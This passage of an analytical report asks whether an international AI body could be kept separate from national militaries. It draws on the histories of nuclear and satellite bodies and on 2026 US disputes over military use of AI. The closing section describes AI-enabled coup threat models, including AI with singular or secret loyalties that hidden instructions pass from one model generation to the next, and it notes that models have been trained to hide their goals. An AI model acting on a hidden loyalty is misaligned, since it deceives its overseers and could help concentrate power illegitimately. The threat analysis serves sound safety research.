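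The commission's custody of the weapons also had a limited effect on who could order an attack. Truman had already taken that decision away from his generals in August 1945, when he ordered them to drop no more atomic bombs on Japan without his permission. Custody backed this order with a physical barrier. After most of the weapons had passed to the military, Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him.

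The programme also stayed secretive. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making weapons or nuclear material, and anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could face execution. The Act also ended most sharing with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. The commission did broaden research by paying for university physics and supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals, but military and civilian work often overlapped. Captain Hyman Rickover, who developed the reactors for nuclear submarines, held posts in the navy and the commission at the same time, so he could in effect send requests from one body to himself at the other.

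### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The American commission was independent of the military in one of the senses set out earlier, since generals did not run it, but it did military work throughout. A civilian AI body could easily end up the same way if the government that controlled it wanted weapons. This lesson applies even if AI has little in common with atomic bombs. The 1946 ownership plan, however, depended on several features of atomic energy that AI lacks.

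Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, the scarce raw material of atomic energy. But Sastry and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review, note that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. As training methods improve, ordinary computers could also become enough to develop AI, as if atomic energy could be made from clay. Mauricio Baker, whose study is also in the review, is more hopeful. He thinks inspection could become no harder than what nuclear arms control has handled before, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

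With AI, it would also be much harder to treat the existence of a facility as a warning. In 1946 almost nobody had a commercial reason to enrich uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI is already a major economic technology, that private companies lead its development, and that knowledge of it is more public and international than knowledge of the bomb was. An authority that banned every large private data centre would close businesses with millions of customers, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would mostly have taken over government-owned plants.

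Spreading data centres across countries would also not give the same protection as spreading nuclear plants. A country that seized a reactor would have needed months or years to make bombs, while one that seized a data centre with a working model inside might use the model the same day. A thief can also copy model weights, which is impossible with plutonium, and Sastry and colleagues find no close nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model.

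People also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about the bomb. By the time the atomic negotiations began, everyone had seen at Hiroshima what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that accident risks from AI seem subtler and depend more on theory, and that accidents may be harder to prevent because AI, unlike a reactor, can adapt to what its operators do. Some of the differences they list should make agreement easier. Today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider these powers' interests less directly opposed.

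The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI for a balance between rivals may be how much an extra advantage is worth. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, more of them add little, so a rival that starts late can still build enough to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would similarly stop mattering. If a stolen model could help its new owner build a better one, a lead of a few months might keep growing, and the other countries' data centres would then be much less of a deterrent than the spare plutonium plants of 1946.

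## Have international bodies founded for peaceful purposes kept military work out?

After the 1946 plan failed, states still founded international bodies around technologies that armies could use. Many of the bodies' treaties contain a peaceful-purposes clause, which limits the body to non-military work or non-military users. Five bodies with such clauses have left a fairly clear record: CERN, the IAEA, Intelsat, the maritime satellite organisation Inmarsat, and the European Space Agency (ESA). CERN has kept military work out most completely, but armies have had little reason to want its research.

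### CERN's duty to publish

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, in 1953. Under the treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available (FCDO, 1960).

The two rules support each other. A government might give a laboratory a weapons project under a harmless name, but the project would lose much of its value if the staff had to publish what they found. It is also easier for outsiders to check whether a laboratory publishes its results than to check what a physicist's work is for.

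CERN has kept to its convention's ban on military work, and is not known to have run a weapons project in more than 70 years. However, its members had little motive to start one there. Britain first tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and both developed their bombs in national laboratories. They did not need an open institute in Geneva that studied particles at energies far above those in a bomb. The convention also limited CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", so the founders chose a subject with few military uses as well as banning military work. The ban would have been much harder to keep if they had asked CERN to design reactors.

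The duty to publish also means CERN cannot control who benefits from its work. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and CERN put the software in the public domain in 1993. Armies now use the web, although CERN never did any work for them.

### The IAEA and fuel for submarines

The IAEA's 1956 statute contains the rule against furthering "any military purpose" that Belfield left out of his draft for an AI agency. The rule covers what the IAEA supplies or supervises, such as reactor fuel, equipment and training. It does not require members to give up their own military programmes, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons when they helped found the agency.

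The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency's inspectors a larger job but a narrower ban to check. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and they accept inspections to show that they comply. The promise does not cover non-explosive military uses such as submarine reactors, so the model safeguards agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for them.

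A state that wants to put enriched uranium in a submarine has to tell the agency, promise not to use the uranium in a weapon, and confirm that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use it only for peaceful activities. The state and the agency then agree, as far as possible, on how long the uranium will stay outside safeguards. The state must keep the agency informed of the total amount, but the agency has no power to approve the military activity and no right to learn its secrets. Inspections resume when the uranium returns to civilian use.

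No state had used this exemption when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Australia has since opened talks with the agency about an arrangement, and so has Brazil, which is developing its own submarine. Some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium that would also work in a bomb, and inspectors could be unable to check that uranium for decades while it is in a submarine.

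The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons programmes outside safeguards and let the agency inspect only civilian sites they have offered. Hatz notes a criticism that the nuclear regime divides countries into ranks, and that AI plans run by a club of advanced states could do the same.

In 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had promised peaceful use to Canada, not to the IAEA, but any body that relies on the word "peaceful" could face the same argument. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India never joined, avoids this problem by banning all nuclear explosives, whatever their purpose.

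The IAEA has kept to its own clause by staying out of weapons work, but it cannot control how people use what they learn from it. For example, an engineer who learns to run a research reactor on an IAEA course can later take a job in a weapons programme.

### Generals on the telephone

Intelsat's permanent agreement does not contain the phrase "peaceful purposes", as the American lawyer John Gantt points out in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (2003). Its founders restricted military use only for specialised services. According to the text reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, Intelsat may supply separate satellites for these services "other than for military purposes". A similar condition applied to specialised services on its main satellites.

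In the copy kept by The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the agreement defines specialised services to include radio navigation, weather observation, space research and broadcasting directly to the public. Intelsat therefore could not have launched a navigation satellite to guide bombers, but it could carry a general's call to his base, because telephone calls, telex and data transmission counted as public services. Gantt adds that, in practice, nobody could tell government traffic from private traffic. The agreement also left relations between each government and its investor in Intelsat to that country's law, so American law largely determined what COMSAT could send.

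The US military also argued that the ban on military use of specialised services did not matter because Intelsat was not offering any, according to *The Future Use of DSCS and Commercial Satellites in the U.S. Navy*, a thesis by an army officer (Zoppa, 1994). The military reasoned that such services would need special equipment that Intelsat's satellites did not have.

The US Navy had hardly used Intelsat before 1992, when it tested a link to the aircraft carrier George Washington. The link sent 1.544 megabits a second to the ship, about three times as much as all the navy's ships in an ocean region could share on the military's own satellites. In a second exercise, the navy used Intelsat to carry intelligence reports, images, telephone calls and medical consultations. These uses were plainly military, but the clause did not cover them because the navy was using what amounted to a private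 telephone line.

Armed forces also built their own satellites. The first ones in the American military network, the Defense Satellite Communications System, began limited service in 1967. By the 1980s the network had satellites that could resist jamming and relay orders to nuclear forces, with communication channels hardened against nuclear effects. Intelsat's satellites had no protection against jamming, which was probably a stronger reason than the treaty for keeping the most sensitive messages off them. Zoppa lists treaty restrictions among ten drawbacks of commercial satellites for the navy, along with rain and the size of the antennas.

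Intelsat seems to have kept to the letter of its clause, but the clause covered so little that this did not keep armies away.

### Inmarsat's argument with the navy

Inmarsat began work in 1979 to give ships better communications, especially in emergencies. Its convention (The Aerospace Corporation, 2021) says the organisation "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes", a much broader clause than Intelsat's. The convention does not define "peaceful", and users disagreed about what the word meant.

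"Peaceful" can be read as non-military, and Inmarsat took a position close to this. Its general counsel explains in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995) that a ship in an armed conflict could use the system only for distress calls, safety and other humanitarian purposes.

The US Navy read "peaceful" as non-aggressive, and held that military activities were peaceful as long as they complied with the UN Charter. The Charter recognises a right of self-defence, and Gantt argues that this must include a right to keep armed forces in preparation. On this view, a frigate on patrol could use Inmarsat to report the position of an enemy submarine.

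Legal scholars now more commonly take "peaceful" to mean "not aggressive", but Persoz (2023) objects that under this reading the principle adds nothing to the UN Charter, which already forbids states to attack each other. The reading is also hard to apply, because governments rarely admit that a war they are fighting is aggressive.

The Gulf War of 1991 tested Inmarsat's position. The US Navy had fitted a few ships with receive-only terminals in 1989. During the crisis it added more than 50 terminals that could also transmit, and by 1994 it had over 200. They carried supply requests, news, encrypted telephone calls and sailors' calls home. Zoppa explains that moving administrative traffic and personal calls to Inmarsat relieved the overloaded military satellites. Even personal calls could therefore help the war effort by freeing military channels for other traffic.

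Inmarsat had not enforced its stricter reading by the time Zoppa wrote. Its structure may help explain this. Auckenthaler describes it as about 60 per cent privately owned, with investors who competed to sell its services. If it had cut off a navy, one of them would have lost a large customer. To enforce the reading, Inmarsat would also have needed to find out whether a ship was taking part in a conflict and what its encrypted calls were about.

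By 1995 the organisation had relaxed its position to let forces acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council use the system, even in combat. This might have covered the coalition's ships in the Gulf, since the Security Council had authorised force against Iraq, though the coalition did not fight under UN command. The new position was still stricter than the US Navy's reading, because it excluded ordinary use by a navy that went to war without the Security Council's backing.

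Reinterpreting Inmarsat's convention was much quicker than amending it. Auckenthaler reports that members took four years to ratify an amendment on communications with aircraft, and that another, on land vehicles, was still unratified after more than six. In a separate case in December 1994, he writes, Inmarsat's assembly of governments read the convention flexibly so that the organisation could create a private company to compete with new satellite networks. He defends this approach by arguing that an organisation's founding treaty is like a constitution and has to adapt. The same argument makes it easier to weaken a clause without a formal vote to repeal it.

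### ESA's turn towards defence

ESA was founded in 1975, and its convention commits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", according to Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence*. The agency had some contact with military users long before it acknowledged a defence role. For example, it helped the EU build the Galileo navigation system, which has an encrypted signal that armed forces can use.

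In June 2025 ESA's Council cleared the way for European Resilience from Space, a programme that would use satellites for resilience and security (ESA, 2025). The EU's Commissioner for Defence and Space spoke at the Council meeting about the links between the two fields. Ministers funded the programme in Bremen that November. In its account of the Bremen meeting, ESA (2025) announced a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called this a historic change.

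The plan provides €1.35 billion over three years and is the first ESA funding for an initiative to support defence programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025). That is about 6 per cent of the €22.3 billion total that ministers approved. The first money will go towards pooling satellite images and filling the gaps between them, so that users can see the same place in detail more often. The images could be used to track floods or tanks. New navigation services and secure communications will support the system. ESA and Poland also agreed to study whether Poland could host a centre for security and dual-use applications.

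The programme is optional, so a member that objects can refuse to pay for it, but that member still belongs to an agency that does defence work. Ministers left subscriptions open into 2026 to give governments time to join.

Defence24 attributes the change to the war in Ukraine, the growing strategic importance of space, and years of advocacy by ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher. The ministers left the convention as it was and adopted much the same reading of "peaceful" that the US Navy had applied to Inmarsat.

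ESA abandoned its peaceful-purposes clause in 2025 if "peaceful" means non-military, but is still complying if it means non-aggressive. The agency went fifty years without funding an openly military programme. The clause may be part of the reason, but Britain and France had their own military satellites for much of that time and did not need ESA to build them.

### Activities, purposes and users

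| Body | What the rule restricts | Who interpreted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Work for military requirements | Member governments | No known weapons work, and little demand for it |
| IAEA | Military use of the agency's help | The agency and its member governments | The agency stayed out of weapons work, but some members kept theirs |
| Intelsat | Military use of specialised services | Mainly each member government, under its own law | Ordinary services carried military traffic |
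| Inmarsat | Any purpose that is not peaceful | The organisation and the navies, which disagreed | Navies used it in wartime, and the organisation relaxed its reading |
| ESA | Any purpose that is not peaceful | Member governments | They approved "non-aggressive" defence work in 2025 |

None of these rules bars armed forces as users. CERN's clause prohibits an activity, while the other four restrict the purposes a body or its services may serve. Purposes are harder to check than activities because they depend on what people intend. An inspector can establish that a state has exploded a nuclear device, but not whether a telephone call was peaceful. A rule against leasing lines to defence ministries would have prevented the George Washington's link to Intelsat, though a ministry might have avoided the rule by hiring a contractor to lease the line.

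The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a list of activities can make "peaceful" more precise. It reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. A government therefore could not justify a lunar fort by arguing that it was purely defensive. The treaty also allows soldiers to take part in scientific research.

The people who interpreted the peaceful-purposes clauses often worked for governments that wanted to use the technology. No court or independent panel settled the disputes over Intelsat, Inmarsat or ESA. Gantt recounts that in 1988 the International Space Station partners could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" meant, so they explicitly let each partner decide for the modules it supplied.

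Governments also used the satellites first and justified the use afterwards. Gantt suggests that naval use of Inmarsat could show that its members understood "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive. But it could equally show that navies broke the rule and nobody stopped them. If practice determines what a clause means, a body that tolerates a few early breaches may end up with a clause that no longer forbids them.

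Five hand-picked cases cannot prove that peaceful-purposes clauses fail whenever armies want a technology. Three of the five bodies work in space, where many governments already favoured the non-aggressive reading. Lawyers also write more about clauses that cause disputes than about those that work. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, explicitly bans military bases and manoeuvres, provides for inspections, and has largely held. But there has been little in Antarctica that armies badly wanted, as with particle physics.

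The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that a ban can hold even when states have strong military reasons to break it. Of the states that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea is known to have built them since, after announcing its withdrawal. The clear ban and the inspections probably helped, but so did American and Soviet pressure on allies and the protection some of them received in return. The treaty also exempted the five states with the most to give up, which had already tested nuclear weapons.

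## Can advanced AI be separated from national militaries?

CERN kept out of weapons work partly because its founders chose a subject that armies did not need. The builders of a general-purpose AI model cannot do the same, because a model that writes billing software for a hospital can also write software for a missile battery, and one that plans a supermarket's deliveries can plan an army's fuel supply. Even satellites were easier to separate. Intelsat could carry military calls, but an army that wanted protection from jamming had to build a different satellite, whereas it may only need to give an AI model different instructions.

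The overlap is closest in computer security. Anthropic has made Mythos 5.2, a model for finding software flaws, available to approved security teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some organisations in an earlier pilot scheme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, by their own count. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were. One analyst at Booz Allen, a contractor to the US military and intelligence agencies, used an earlier version to review 138 collections of code in 12 days. The company says such a review used to take a larger team several months.

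Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, which works best when a request is openly about weapons. But a request to find flaws in an engine controller can look the same whether it comes from a ferry company, a navy or a saboteur. A ban on "military AI" would therefore have to limit who may use the model, or what they may use it for.

### How an economic lead becomes a military one

Even a fully enforced ban on military access to an AI model would not stop the model from changing the balance of power. Bostrom argues that any sufficiently large gap in economic development would probably also create a gap in military power, and some economic models of AGI predict extremely fast growth.

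Suppose two countries start with equal economies and each spends 3 per cent of its income on its armed forces. One uses AI to grow by 20 per cent a year, while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years, the first country's military budget is 4.6 times the second's, even if none of its weapons use AI. The first country would need years to build ships and train crews with that money, and the second could still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons, but the second country's government would have good reason to worry long before the ten years were over.

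A rule separating an international AI body from national militaries cannot solve this problem. Sharing AI's profits and civilian uses among many countries, as Bostrom and MacAskill propose in different ways, would help more.

### The American military and its AI suppliers

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already buys from the leading AI companies. In June and July 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

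The US military has also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly assisted with targeting in Iran and was involved in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. It is unclear from these reports how much officers relied on Claude's answers.

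OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some limits on military use of their AI. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also accepted military work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

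In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused this term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

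Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms exclude much ordinary military work, whereas Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion mentions only the two narrower prohibitions.

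The government acted against Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached different results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August. The government had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record offered to justify these measures "slim". Her earlier *Anthropic vs DOW preliminary injunction ruling* noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the defence department could stop using Claude and look for another supplier.

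In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal outcome depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the sort of danger Congress had in mind, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

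The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

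An international body whose charter barred military work would build refusals into its models, the same feature of Anthropic's models that mattered to the majority. The ruling would let the department keep the body's models out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but a body that wanted no military customers would lose little as a result.

The wider order that Lin rejected would be far more dangerous to an international body. The largest American cloud companies are defence contractors, so if a similar order banned contractors from doing any business with the body, it could lose its rented data centres. Anthropic could challenge the order because it is an American company with constitutional rights. An international body would need its host agreement to give it a comparable way to sue.

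### What host governments can demand

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. If officials decide that a model has advanced cyber abilities, its developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating companies can choose those partners together with the government, and the departments designing the scheme include the Department of Defense, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA).

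The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. But a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. If they could not, and an international body hired one of them as its contractor, the NSA might test the body's model before most of the body's members could.

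Export controls could hinder the body even earlier, while it was still building its model. In 2026 the United States used them to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a body in Texas might need a licence before its own Japanese engineers could work on its model. Unwire.hk reports that customers can now use Mythos for work covered by American arms export rules, but only in a special region of Amazon's cloud. Amazon staffs that region with US citizens in the United States, and a multinational laboratory could hardly staff itself that way.

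The officials who coordinate American AI policy also have close ties to national security. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

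The force has a coordinating role and no announced power to take over a laboratory. But an international body in the United States would probably have to deal with it, and the force's stated aim is to keep America ahead. That would be awkward for a body that wanted to slow development or share its models with a rival.

China's policy of military-civil fusion goes further by encouraging private companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, so that civilian research helps the army and military research helps industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s and in 2017 became chairman of a central commission to direct it. A law from the same year requires Chinese organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and an earlier law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property. The policy may work less smoothly in practice,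 because private companies have often found it hard to win military contracts.

Military-civil fusion matters little for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as long as the organisation sticks to cooperation and governance, because it would have few models that an army would want. If it later began to build AI, its host agreement might protect its offices and staff, but the Chinese companies that supplied its chips and engineers would still have duties to the state. American companies have such duties too, but Anthropic was able to sue the US government and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company would have much less chance of suing its government and winning.

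### Six rules and a request from a navy

Rules that effectively separate an international AI body from national militaries would need to cover who uses its models and for what, as well as its finances, staff, publications and legal immunity. Suppose the Dutch navy asks a jointly owned AI body with data centres in the United States for its best model, to find flaws in the software of the navy's own frigates. This is about as defensive as a military request can be, so it is a good test of the rules.

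A rule based on who the user is would bar the navy from using the model, whatever its purpose. The navy could then ask a shipyard to make the same request. Banning a shipyard that builds ferries as well as frigates would hurt civilian shipping, but a ban that covered only the navy would be easy to avoid. The rule should therefore cover anyone working on a military customer's behalf, and the shipyard would have to say whose ships the code was for. The body would also need to check these statements, because some shipyards would lie.

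Checking how a navy uses an AI model is difficult because navies keep their ships' code secret. The Dutch navy would probably want to run the model on its own computers, where the international body could not see what sailors asked it. Forethought points out that contracts for government AI often forbid the company to keep data. If the body accepted such terms, it could not tell whether the navy was also using the model to study a radar that Turkish frigates use. If the navy instead sent its code to the body, foreign engineers might learn the weaknesses of Dutch warships.

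The speed of the work makes checking harder still. The Booz Allen analyst got through more than 11 collections of code a day, and a human inspector would have to keep up while understanding each request. The body could use another AI model to flag suspicious requests for people to examine, but a navy could still ask about an enemy's software without naming the ship it came from.

A ban on defence money would not stop the body from serving the navy for free. The ban is meant to keep the body from coming to depend on military customers. The 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million per company, about a sixth of what CERN's member states contribute in a year. A laboratory with CERN's budget could probably survive without that much, but the loss would be noticeable. The ban would also have to cover contributions that a finance ministry pays on condition that the body does work for the navy.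 It could hardly cover general contributions, because governments would fund both the body and their armed forces from taxes.

Staff can carry skills and information between an international AI body and national militaries. Governments often second officials to international bodies, lending them for a few years while they keep their jobs at home. A naval officer on secondment could learn how to use the body's model and report what he had seen to his commander. The UN Charter already forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, so a ban on serving officers and intelligence staff would prevent the most direct conflict of loyalties.

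A ban on everyone who had ever served in the military would go too far. South Korea, one of the founders in MacAskill's plan, conscripts men, so the ban would exclude most of its male engineers. Former officers may also know best how to protect a data centre from spies. A reasonable compromise would be a waiting period of a few years before joining, and another before returning to defence work. AI companies have no general rule of this kind. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was most recently deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense, according to Broadband Breakfast.

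The duty to publish worked well for CERN, and it would discourage the Dutch navy, because navies don't want flaws in their ships' software made public. An AI body could not copy the duty in full. Publishing its model weights would let any navy use the model, and publishing flaws immediately would let attackers exploit them before anyone had repaired them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a ship at sea may need longer. The body could instead publish a list of its customers, how much they used its models and for what kind of work, and release the details of flaws only after repairs.

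Immunity from requisition laws matters most in the host state. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first and, as Bostrom notes, can also force companies to disclose what their technology can do. If an American contractor ran the body's model, the US Navy might not have to ask the body, because the government could send an order to the contractor. The Dutch navy has no such power over an American company. The rule on users would then bind every member's armed forces except the host's, which is worse than having no rule.

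A treaty for an AI body could borrow wording from a 1946 convention that protects the UN's property from requisition "wherever located and by whomsoever held". That wording would cover equipment in a contractor's building. The treaty would also have to mention model weights, chips and rented data centres, and protect contractors who refused an order.

The treaty should not rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the main American statute on the subject, because the act lets the President withdraw an organisation's immunities by executive order. Congress can still override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute. Immunity also would not stop a government willing to break the law and send soldiers.

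Under all six rules, the Dutch navy would not get the model, but it could still benefit from the body's use of it. Warships and merchant ships use some of the same commercial software, for example in office computers and navigation equipment. The body could look for flaws in this software and send fixes to the companies that make it, and the navy would receive them along with every shipping line. The navy would have to find another model to check the code in its missile launchers.

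### The case for letting armies in

It may be too much to ask a navy not to use advanced AI to find flaws in its own ships. If its enemies have capable models, they can exploit the flaws it misses, and sailors could die as a result. Refusing to help a navy repair its own ships also seems unlikely to promote peace.

Some rivals would not accept limits on the military use of AI. If a coalition of democracies kept its best AI from its armies while China's military made full use of China's, the coalition would give up an advantage and get nothing in return. Its members' armies might then be unable to protect the international AI body.

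Many people also think that elected governments should decide how armies fight. In April the acting US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the President and his department, "not a tech company" (Fox News). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that an AI supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. This objection is stronger against an international body than against a company. The Dutch parliament can change the laws that bind a Dutch company, but if an international body refused to let the Dutch navy use its AI, some of the officials responsible would answer to foreign governments.

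The first argument is weaker if several companies sell good models, because a navy refused by one can buy from another. Letting suppliers set limits may also help defence in the long run. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made this argument in a court filing supporting Anthropic. They warned that punishing safeguards would discourage companies from building them and could cut the government off from useful models, such as Mythos.

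The reply fails if the body has a monopoly. Under the MAGIC plan, nobody else could lawfully train a comparable model, and MacAskill's project would have a monopoly on AGI for at least a while. The Dutch navy could not then get a comparable model elsewhere. A complete ban on military users would be tolerable only if it also applied to the navies the Dutch might have to fight, and if somebody could verify that. Separation is therefore easiest for a small laboratory, whose models armies do not need, and hardest for a monopoly, where military control would be most dangerous. A monopoly would probably have to offer defensive help to all its members on equal terms, with its own staff running the model.

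The argument from democracy is weaker than it looks. An elected parliament can choose to limit its own army by treaty, as many did when they banned chemical weapons. A standard of "any lawful use" also limits the military only as much as the law does. Forethought points out that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could cancel it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Legislatures often lack the access and skills to find out how the armed forces use AI, so a government that insists on "any lawful use" is largely asking to set its own limits.

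Better national laws could also solve that problem without separating advanced AI from national militaries. Forethought proposes that governments keep full records of their AI use, that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to courts or legislative committees, and that auditors gain more power to examine secret programmes. An international body could make such laws a condition of its defensive help. For example, it would check the software on the Dutch navy's frigates only if the Dutch parliament could find out what else the navy was doing with AI.

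## Would separation from the military reduce monopolies on force?

Separation means refusing work such as checking the Dutch navy's missile launchers. That is a real drawback, so separation ought to make a monopoly on force less likely in return. Whether it does depends on who might gain the monopoly. Separation can make it harder for a president or a general to take over a country, though only under conditions that may not hold. It does little to stop one country from dominating the others, and it could make an international AI body more dangerous.

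### Why coups have needed so many people

Plotters in a military coup usually try to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the new government, rather than defeat the rest of the army. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described this method in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. They do this because soldiers don't want to kill their colleagues and want to end up on the winning side. The plotters might seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Or they might call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anybody objects.

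A tenth of the army can sometimes take power this way if the other nine tenths do nothing. But the plotters have to recruit that tenth, and the rest have to believe them. Davidson thinks this would be extremely hard in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Powell and Thyne list coups from the same period in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), and in their codebook at the University of Kentucky they count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

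Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but an elected leader can still remove the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the clearest case. Such a leader needs fewer soldiers but still needs many officials to carry out his orders.

### How AI could replace the accomplices

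In an AI-enabled coup, AI would replace these soldiers and officials, and in the extreme case one person could carry out the coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are considering AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to fight. This was far beyond the AI of 2025. They describe three dangers, which they call singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

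Singular loyalty means an AI system obeys one person or a small group above everyone else. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because war seems close. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. If the head of state later orders the robots to close the legislature, they may obey. Davidson adds that current American law might allow an army to program its robots to follow the commander-in-chief.

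If no army could get AI of this quality, the president would still have to persuade human soldiers. An international body's ban on military users would keep such AI from armies only if the body had a monopoly on it or every other supplier refused armies too. The ban would also not cover the police, the prosecutors or the tax office. Forethought warns that loyal AI systems in civilian government could expand surveillance and help a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. For an executive coup, these systems might be more useful than robot soldiers.

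An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while following somebody else's hidden instructions. For example, the head of an AI project might replace the engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to each later one. Years later, one of these generations might design an army's drones. The army would test the drones carefully, but the people who could have noticed the change would have left the project long before. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their goals, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this deception as basic and easy to discover.

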